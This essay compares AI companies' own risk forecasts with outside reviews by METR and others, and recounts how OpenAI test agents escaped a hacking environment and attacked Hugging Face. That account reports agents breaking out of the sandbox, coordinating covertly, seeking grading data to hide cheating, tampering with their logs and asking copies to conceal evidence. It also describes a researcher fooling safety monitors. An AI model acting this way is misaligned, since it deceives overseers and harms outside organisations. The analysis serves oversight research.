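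Anthropic supports the claim about hidden flaws with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way it trained the new models, and its tests of their behaviour. It concludes that a hidden flaw is "unlikely" from two of the arguments, "somewhat unlikely" from the other two, and "very unlikely" from all four together.

Whether that is reasonable depends on how independent the four arguments are. Suppose you start with a 20% chance of a hidden flaw, and each argument's evidence is three times as likely if the model is sound as if it is flawed. Four independent arguments would reduce the chance to 0.3%. But if all four share a weakness, such as models behaving well because they recognize tests, together they may reduce it little more than a single argument would, which is to about 8%.

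Anthropic acknowledges this kind of weakness. It lists four limitations of the misalignment section: models may be better at acting covertly than it believes, they may recognize tests more often than it believes, their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they get bigger, and some flaws that appear only in particular situations may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing about the August report as a whole in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points and then leaves its conclusions unchanged. Kahneman's curriculum team similarly carried on as before after hearing how long other teams had taken.

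According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the 186-page document, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also raised an earlier rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. The earlier rating was too favourable because Anthropic had not noticed the gap, so more honesty would not have corrected it. Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was less confident in it, because the models had become too capable for its best tests to measure.

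A company willing to raise its own risk ratings is doing more than reassuring the public. But we can't calculate a Brier score for a rating of "low", because it doesn't state a probability. If our chemical company called its accident risk "low", one reader might take that to mean 1% a year and another 0.01%.

Anthropic also sets capability thresholds that determine when it must take further steps. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, summarizes the policy's threshold for automated research as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI. Anthropic adopted this version of the policy in July 2026, shortly before the report. Because it chooses its own thresholds, much as the leaders of clinical trials choose their own completion dates, the fact that a threshold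 hasn't been crossed is weaker evidence about the danger than it seems.

### Four reviews

METR has published reviews of four of Anthropic's risk assessments that allow a comparison between the two organizations' conclusions.

| Anthropic's assessment | Anthropic's rating | METR on the rating | METR on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, summer 2025 | Very low | Agreed | Mostly adequate |
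| Automated research, February 2026 | Very low | Agreed | Inadequate |
| Misalignment, August 2026 | Low | Agreed, as a best guess | Far from adequate to rule out misalignment |
| Automated research, August 2026 | Low | Agreed | Understated how much research had sped up |

METR agreed with the rating every time, but was less satisfied with the arguments in 2026 than in 2025.

The first assessment concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 was too unreliable on complex tasks to carry it out, could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists three significant disagreements and nine minor ones. The most important was that a model might act on bad motives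 without writing them down, so reading its reasoning would not reveal them. METR still thought this unlikely to matter, mainly because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had caused no such trouble.

None of METR's twelve disagreements was that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. This is only weak evidence of optimism bias, because METR's job was to look for flaws in an argument for safety, and a reviewer doing that will rarely find an excess of caution.

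One of METR's questions uncovered a mistake. Anthropic had first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that is penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down while still having them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic's staff had the relevant records but hadn't looked at them closely enough until METR asked. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had spoken to only one by the time it published.

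#### A survey of 16 employees

In February 2026, Anthropic said there was a "very low" risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had nearly reached the top score on most of the tests that would once have been enough to assess this risk, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey. It asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

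The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 would have chosen it whether they thought the chance was 40% or 0.1%. METR points out in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that such answers can't support a rating of "very low". METR also recommended surveying more employees, but that would not have solved this problem.

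Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question. METR considered the summary inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

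Following up only the worrying answers biases a survey even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose one employee thinks the model is nowhere near the threshold but accidentally ticks "likely", while another thinks it is close but accidentally ticks "unlikely". The company will contact only the first, so only that employee will get a chance to correct the mistake. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in this case, though it had read only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It also noted that the survey's introduction told employees their answers would help rule the threshold in or out, and that a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

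METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed. Some of the evidence that persuaded it did not exist in February, so Anthropic could not have used it. But Anthropic also had evidence that it left out of the report and that METR found meaningful, including examples of the model's mistakes. The employees who wrote the report may therefore have had better reasons for their conclusion than the ones they published.

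METR's objection to the scope of Anthropic's argument mattered more than the survey. Anthropic had argued that its model could not fully automate research. METR replied that AI could speed up research dramatically long before fully automating it, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

#### Safe because the models are limited

The third review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was fairly quick and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring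 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The distinction matters for predicting whether the next model will be safe. A chemical plant that is safe because its valves are sound will probably still be safe when it doubles production, but one that is safe only because it stores very little gas may not be. METR had already relied partly on limited abilities in 2025, and Anthropic has since released much more capable models.

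It is also becoming harder to show that a model's abilities are limited. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some tasks that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had solved, and the tests were too easy to establish an upper limit on what it could do. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate major research projects lasting several weeks. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on what it already knew about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee. If those scores had been misleading, METR could easily have repeated the error, as stock analysts do when they follow a company's own guidance.

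### Had research already doubled its pace?

The fourth comparison concerns how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was substantial, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

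On those figures, Anthropic's public statement was, by the company's own estimate, only a little more likely to be right than wrong. The chance that the speed-up had passed 2 could have been 40%, for example, but someone who read "not yet" would probably have guessed far lower. This differs from the case of the banks that stated a lower risk than their interest rates implied, because both versions of Anthropic's report put the speed-up below 2. The public statement left out most of the doubt, although Anthropic did acknowledge growing uncertainty about the risks of autonomous AI in general, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported at the time.

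METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic this time. A small team spent 11 weeks on the question, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The team compared how fast Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable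 analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the evidence could help competitors. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

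In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

This doesn't quite concede METR's point about July. The threshold counts expected as well as observed acceleration, so a company can cross it by changing its forecast, even if its models stay the same. Even METR's figures leave room for argument. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Cotra (2026) read the assessment and the policy together and concluded, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right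 now*, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

It is also unclear which answer Anthropic had an incentive to give. Faster progress is a danger under its safety policy but good news for potential investors. A company may also face investor lawsuits if it plays down a danger in a securities filing and the danger turns out to be real. So we can't infer much about Anthropic's sincerity from its statement becoming more alarming.

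Before METR's investigation, many outsiders expected less acceleration than Anthropic did. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. About six weeks before METR published, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in its documentation for a new model. If METR's estimate is about right, Anthropic was closer than these outsiders.

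METR therefore seems to have moved from below Anthropic's estimate to slightly above its public one after seeing the company's data. METR's independence had not been enough to get the answer right, because public models alone gave little sign of the acceleration. Insiders seem to have an information advantage here, which outsiders can share if the company gives them access.

### What employees say about their own speed

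Cotra mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff that internal models now speed up their work about 12-fold, which is much more than a doubling. There is good reason to distrust such figures, because the developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

Outsiders had criticized earlier figures on these grounds. In a discussion that wunan posted on the forum LessWrong, Hjalmar Wijk suspected that the numbers were inflated in a survey where Anthropic's heaviest users of AI reported a median speed-up of 2x and a mean above 3x. When a later survey gave a fourfold gain in productivity, Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it. Redwood suggested that Anthropic should say so if it didn't find the survey very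 meaningful.

Cotra reached a figure close to 12 by a different route, starting from METR's finding that overall progress had doubled. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power, and METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Let s be the share of earlier progress that came from software, and k the factor by which software progress has sped up. Then a doubling requires

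2 = k × s + (1 − s)

k has to be 3 if software accounted for half of earlier progress, or 2.5 if it accounted for two-thirds. Cotra gives a similar range, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes their labour and computing power matter equally, so software progress grows with the square root of labour. Going two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. Keeping up that pace takes still more, because each improvement is harder to find than the last and faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. She therefore estimates that about 10 times as much labour is needed, though she calls the estimate very uncertain and thinks substantially more or less is plausible.

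The two figures agree better than one might expect, but this is weak evidence that either is right, because squaring magnifies any error in the starting point. If half of earlier progress came from software, the ends of METR's interval, 1.5 and 2.8, would imply 4 and 21 times as much labour, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Employee estimates of 5 or 20 would therefore also have matched. Cotra also had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the redacted evidence.

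Still, if she is roughly right, the employees were not exaggerating much, and the critics' suspicion would be wrong about the latest figure. The results for developers in METR's trial may not apply to researchers using much better models more than a year later.

METR (2026) asked a similar question in a wider survey of technical workers. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they had in mind past results about exaggerated gains. If so, they were insiders taking the outside view, although this may also have made them too sceptical about the acceleration at Anthropic.

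Employees' enthusiasm for their own tools would make a company's estimate of this risk too high, because an employee who overestimates how much Claude helps will also overestimate how close Anthropic is to its threshold. In the February survey, by contrast, the reassuring answer was that Claude could not do a researcher's job. A company could ask the same employees, in the same week, how much the model speeds up their work and whether it could replace a junior colleague. If they reported a tenfold speed-up but saw no chance of replacement, the company would need to explain at least one of the answers.

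### Beyond Anthropic

Nearly all of these comparisons involve one company and one reviewer. The main other evidence comes from a pilot that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk that AI agents working inside these companies could start operating without permission or control. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement, the companies let METR test internal models, read their reasoning and see non-public evidence. METR looked at whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm on purpose.

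The pilot shows that outside access of this kind is possible at more than one company, but not whether the other three companies judge their own risks the way Anthropic does. METR assessed the danger itself instead of checking an estimate that each company had already published, so there are no pairs of company and outside estimates to compare.

The most direct test of a company's safeguards again took place at Anthropic, where a METR researcher spent weeks playing the part of a misbehaving AI model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But according to METR (2026), the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same, because the company can read much of their reasoning. This conclusion assumes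 that models have to write down their plans, which METR had questioned in its first review.

### How much a reviewer's agreement is worth

METR's agreement is only another forecast, so how much it should reassure us depends on how often METR would agree with a wrong rating. Suppose 90% of companies' low-risk ratings are correct, and METR agrees with 95% of the correct ones. If it also agrees with 70% of the wrong ones, because it sees mostly what the company shows it, its agreement raises the chance that the risk is low only from 90% to 92%. If it agrees with just 20% of the wrong ones, the chance rises to 98%. An eleven-week investigation is therefore much stronger evidence than a quick reading of the company's own report, even if both reach the same verdict.

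Anthropic could have vetoed the reviews of the February report and of the August section on misalignment. A company with a veto can block unfavorable reviews, which would make the published record look too good. However, Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the February report, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared. METR published both reviews, including its criticisms, and Anthropic redacted nothing from either. For the acceleration study, Anthropic could redact but not veto, and it redacted a great deal. In the four-company pilot, the companies had no editorial control over METR's public report.

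Anthropic did not pay METR for the acceleration study, though it gave METR free use of its models, so METR had little financial reason to be lenient. But METR needed Anthropic's cooperation and may want it again.

A company that expected a damning review would have good reason to refuse one, so the average AI company's estimates may be less reliable than those METR has seen. Even Anthropic didn't use every check available to it. Mowshowitz notes that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so when he wrote about it.

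The reviewers may also be biased. People who choose to work on AI risk probably worry about it more than most people do, which could make METR too critical of a company's arguments. However, this evidently didn't lead METR's staff to overestimate how fast AI research was accelerating.

Outcomes can't yet show who is right, because a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about the risk, just as the shuttle's 24 safe flights before Challenger's last were. Smaller incidents, such as the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, provide more outcomes to check. Predictions about how models will perform could also be checked within months, unlike a risk rating of "low". In its first review, METR recommended that Anthropic make more of these predictions.

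## What AI company staff and outsiders foresaw before the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, some of them escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told the agents to attack it. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI realized its own agents were responsible.

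For OpenAI, this was a risk to its own organization, and it happened. Nobody seems to have published a probability for it beforehand, so we can't compare Brier scores for OpenAI and outsiders. But both had written about what these models could do and how they misbehaved, which gives some idea of what each expected.

### Could the models do it?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) the day after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. Epoch AI argued that the exact details would have been hard to predict but that the models' ability to carry out such an attack was no surprise. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could consistently take over a realistic simulation of a company's network, which it estimated would take human experts several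 working days.

Some of the evidence in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) dates from before the attack, though an article written afterwards can pick out the evidence that fits what happened. On 11 May, academic researchers published ExploitGym, the set of hacking tasks that OpenAI's agents were attempting in July. Willison quotes the paper's results, in which one of Anthropic's models solved 157 of the 898 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120. OpenAI had helped run these tests, so it knew two months before the attack that its models could turn real software flaws into working attacks.

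OpenAI's official view was more reassuring. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the new models' abilities and risks, is dated 9 July, two days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. The card states that GPT-5.6 Sol could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself in cybersecurity tests. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models' "theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". The card may still have been right about GPT-5.6 Sol, since a more capable unreleased model drove most of the attack. But anyone who relied on the card would have expected less of the models than someone who had read the institute's results.

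In *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, the author of the Epoch AI article explains that he was making a claim only about ability. Whether an attack would happen also depended on other things. Suppose that in June someone was 95% sure that the models were capable of such an attack. They also gave a 50% chance that some agents would attempt one during a test, a 20% chance that the test environment would then fail to contain them, and a 50% chance that nobody would stop them in time. The chance of an attack would be

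0.95 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 4.8%

Being certain of the models' ability would raise the forecast only to 5%, so it depends much more on the other three numbers. Two of those were about how OpenAI ran its tests, which its staff could find out but most outsiders could not.

### What OpenAI knew about its own tests

The system card includes a forecast of how GPT-5.6 Sol would misbehave inside OpenAI. Researchers took records of real coding work at the company, had the new model continue the work in a simulation, and graded its behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 includes disabling monitoring systems and getting around security controls, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached it more often than GPT-5.5 did. Level 4 is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and the researchers saw none. They considered misbehaviour rare overall.

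This forecast seems to have been about right for everyday work, because OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored real use of the model. But the hacking tests were very different from everyday work. OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards to measure the most the models could do. Many of the tasks were also probably impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 60% to 70% can be solved, and their paper had warned in May that some might have no solution.

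OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in a later experiment, models could become more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests when OpenAI gave them the same instructions and software as in ChatGPT. Estimating the rate of misbehaviour in the tests from ordinary use could therefore give far too low a figure.

Even a very low rate of attacks per agent can be dangerous if a company runs enough agents. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, says in Patel (2026), *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, that OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. If each of 30,000 agents independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an attack, the chance that at least one would do so would be 95%. OpenAI's agents also shared their discoveries, so one agent's success could help many others.

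OpenAI also had a more specific warning. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another internal model that had earlier got around the limits of its test environment to post its results on a public website. OpenAI paused access to that model, added monitoring and then restored limited access. But it left these new safeguards off during the hacking tests because they would have interfered with measuring the models' abilities.

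OpenAI's account of the attack shows how long there had been signs of trouble.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | Security staff respond to an outage that agents caused, and hacking tests later resume |
| 9 July | OpenAI dates its system card |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
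| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The leaders who handled the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance, so the information was split among different people, as in the accidents that Turner studied. OpenAI had programs that checked models' reasoning for misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. Staff may also have grown used to models cheating, as NASA's engineers grew used to damaged O-rings, but OpenAI's account doesn't establish this.

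Commercial pressure doesn't fully explain why organizations overlook such hazards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell models, recorded 19 unauthorized actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber testing, including attempts to insert malicious code into a public software project. OpenAI's failure was not unique, since Anthropic and Meta have also reported that models got out of test environments.

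### What outsiders missed

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol about two weeks before the attack and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way (METR, 2026). OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR considered it "a reassuring sign" that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse.

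That is reasonable if the monitoring covers everything, but monitors can only catch misbehaviour where they are running. Suppose our chemical company has gas alarms in every building except one storeroom. A long record of detected leaks would show that the alarms work, but the company still wouldn't know whether gas was leaking in the storeroom. METR did warn that future models might learn to evade monitoring, and that it could not check for this without much deeper access to OpenAI's systems.

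METR's pilot with four AI companies came closer to predicting the attack. METR found that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge (*Progress Report*, 2026). The July attack was somewhat different because OpenAI had started the agents itself, but METR was right that agents inside an AI company might do something serious before anyone there noticed.

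The podcast host Robert Wiblin reports that Cotra and her colleague Hjalmar Wijk led that project. They later spent six days at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, investigating the attack for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Few outsiders could have been better prepared, but Cotra wrote in August that the attack had surprised her. She listed five things she had got wrong when the investigation began.

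She had assumed that a few agents got out separately, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those worked together to attack Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, though she had thought that reports of them leaving each other notes might be garbled. She had also thought that they wanted to steal the answers to their tasks, but most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about how the test was scored, so that they could hide their cheating. She was also surprised that agents often helped each other when it did nothing for their own tasks, and that some had tampered with records of their own activity.

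OpenAI had made the same mistake about the agents' aims in its first disclosure, where it said that they had broken into Hugging Face to get the test solutions. The insiders had the records, but at first they understood those aims no better than Cotra did.

Cotra's list is about an attack that had already happened, so it isn't a record of failed forecasts. But someone who couldn't guess these details after the first reports would probably not have predicted them in June. Still, a warning to OpenAI that its agents might get out of a hacking test and attack another company would have been useful, and predicting details like the message board would have added little.

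Others were also surprised. Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Platformer, wrote that readers would have dismissed the same events in a story as "too on the nose". Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* says that an OpenAI researcher known as Roon "seems spooked". Yet the companies' critics and staff had already noticed part of the problem. In *GPT-5.6*, written when only approved users could try the model, Mowshowitz worried about its willingness to override users' restrictions and mentioned that Micah Carroll of OpenAI found its misbehaviour in coding work concerning.

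#### The danger of hindsight

All these warnings look clearer now than they did in June. The same test results would also have made many other accidents look possible, such as agents attacking a bank or deleting a hospital's records. But nobody goes back to count the evidence for accidents that didn't happen, just as nobody counts the worrying memos at plants that never had one.

Hindsight can also make a safeguard look better than it was. OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from investigating this attack, then found that its current monitors would have flagged the first signs more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is good evidence that the current monitors would catch a repeat of the attack, but weaker evidence that the early July monitors would have caught the original or that the current ones would catch a different kind of attack.

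### Employees who doubt their own companies

Many people who work at AI companies are less optimistic than OpenAI's experience might suggest. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports for Axios that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be solved, while others think the companies should stop training new models. Several said executives were out of touch with how serious the risks had become.

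The article relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, including some outside the companies, so it can't show how common these doubts are. If only 1% of a company's 5,000 employees were worried, there would still be 50 worried people for a reporter to find. Anonymity may help people say what they believe, but people who aren't worried have less reason to contact a journalist.

Some of these doubts came before the Hugging Face attack, and others were a response to it. In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that experts at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were warning about AI, and that some had resigned in protest. After July, a source told Axios that the attack had changed how AI companies thought about safety.

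It is also unclear whether concern rises or falls with seniority. Mills' sources considered their executives less worried than themselves, but a researcher quoted in Fortune (2026) said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both could be true if the researcher meant senior researchers and Mills' sources meant the people who decide when to release a product.

#### Private beliefs and official positions

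In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. That month, according to Mills, he also wrote that AI development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

The estimates are consistent if Hubinger expects most of the danger to come from later models. For example, a 0.01% risk this year that doubled every year would add up to about 10% over ten years. His long-term estimate may also include the risk from other companies' models, in which case it would be only partly an estimate of own-organization risk. It also can't be scored in the usual way, because nobody would be left to score it if the event happened.

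The companies have also warned of risks in their official statements. In June, The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that "the risks are clearly here" and calling for binding regulation. But a warning about AI in general commits a company to much less than a statement that its own next test is unsafe. A general warning can also serve as advertising, because calling a model dangerous makes it sound powerful.

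Companies' statements about their own models are more useful, but they have to be compared with employees' views about the same models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because of potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Anthropic said that month it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. The employees in Mills' article spoke in November about unreleased models, some of which may not have existed in August, so their doubts don't show that Anthropic had misstated its beliefs.

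Both companies replied to Mills. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It added that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed part of one recent model's training to improve security. The Hugging Face attack supports Anthropic's point about internal models, since the model that drove it was never meant for release. Neither company gave a probability of harm or said how many employees share the doubts.

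An employee's worry is evidence against the claim that insiders always underestimate their own organization's risks, but it doesn't show that the employee is right. Anthropic may attract people who were already worried about AI, while those who become most worried may leave, as Jacob Coxon did in September. According to another Fortune article (2026), he said that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The average opinion of current staff therefore depends on who joins and leaves, as well as on what they learn from working there.

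### Asking staff and outsiders the same questions

Surveys can avoid some of these problems by asking people inside and outside AI companies the same questions. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked five groups about the American economy: employees of AI companies, academic economists, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and economic growth of 2.5% a year, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 1.7% to 2.0%.

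Working at an AI company evidently did not make the typical respondent expect much faster growth. But groups with the same median can still give different weight to extreme outcomes, such as catastrophes. The employees also had no special knowledge of the whole economy, though they might have some about their own company's models.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly asks AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and others about the future of AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were saying about imminent superintelligence. Those leaders' comments were public statements, so the comparison doesn't show what ordinary employees privately expected. It also doesn't cleanly separate insiders from outsiders, because the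 panel includes people from industry.

One of the panel's forecasts already looks too cautious. In November 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about 6% a year. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician has since used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. On this question, the executives' expectations of fast progress were more accurate than the panel's median. But one result doesn't show that the executives are better forecasters, and the superintelligence they warned about has not arrived.

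Predicting faster progress is also different from predicting whether a company can keep its own agents under control. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a later round of the panel, with questions about AI research and about technology companies' value and hiring. These questions are closer to a company's own affairs, but they still don't concern accidents. Researchers could more directly ask a company's testing team, its employees in other departments and outside security experts whether the company's agents will break into another organization's systems within the next six months. Several companies have already reported agents getting out of test environments in 2026, so researchers might not have to wait long for enough outcomes to compare the three groups' forecasts.

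## Methods that correct forecasts about one's own organization

An organization can misjudge its own risks because its people reason badly, because what they know never reaches the forecaster, or because the forecaster gains from stating a number they don't believe. A method that corrects one of these causes may do nothing about the others. For example, an anonymous survey can reveal what engineers believe, but it won't help if the engineers are as optimistic as their managers.

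### Starting from the base rate

Reference class forecasting corrects for biased judgement by comparing an estimate with the record of similar projects. Suppose our chemical company wants to build a production line, and its engineers estimate the cost at $10 million. The company collects similar projects, such as 40 production lines at other chemical plants, calculates how much each one overran its estimate, and ranks the overruns. If half of the projects overran by more than 15% and a tenth by more than 60%, a budget of $11.5 million has an even chance of being enough, and a budget of $16 million has a 90% chance. The company then decides how much risk of an overrun it can accept and sets the budget to match.

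*From Nobel Prize to project management* describes the first practical use of the method, for a planned tram line in Edinburgh. British transport planners have used it since 2004, according to the UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*.

The company doesn't need to know whether earlier estimates were too low because planners were optimistic or because they were dishonest, since it adds the extra amount that similar projects turned out to need. But two of the method's main advocates have disagreed about how well it works against dishonesty. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, reports that Flyvbjerg saw little potential for it where politics is the main cause of error. Kahneman told Park that it should also reduce deliberate misstatement, provided an independent agency does the checking.

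Pure reference class forecasting ignores what the engineers know about this particular production line. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a correction that uses both kinds of information. The forecaster chooses a reference class, finds its average outcome, makes an intuitive forecast, and estimates how well such forecasts have predicted outcomes in the past. The last step combines them:

corrected forecast = base rate + predictiveness × (intuitive forecast − base rate)

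Predictiveness is the correlation between past forecasts and outcomes. If it is 0, the forecaster should state the base rate, and if it is 1, the forecaster can keep the intuitive forecast. A company without such records can estimate predictiveness by asking how often its staff could tell which of two projects will do better. Kahneman and Tversky double the proportion of correct picks and subtract one, so someone who would be right 60% of the time has a predictiveness of about 0.2.

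Take a researcher who feels 80% sure that a clinical trial will finish on time, when only 13% of the trials that Benjamin and colleagues checked did. With a predictiveness of 0.2, the corrected forecast is

13% + 0.2 × (80% − 13%) = 26.4%, or about 26%

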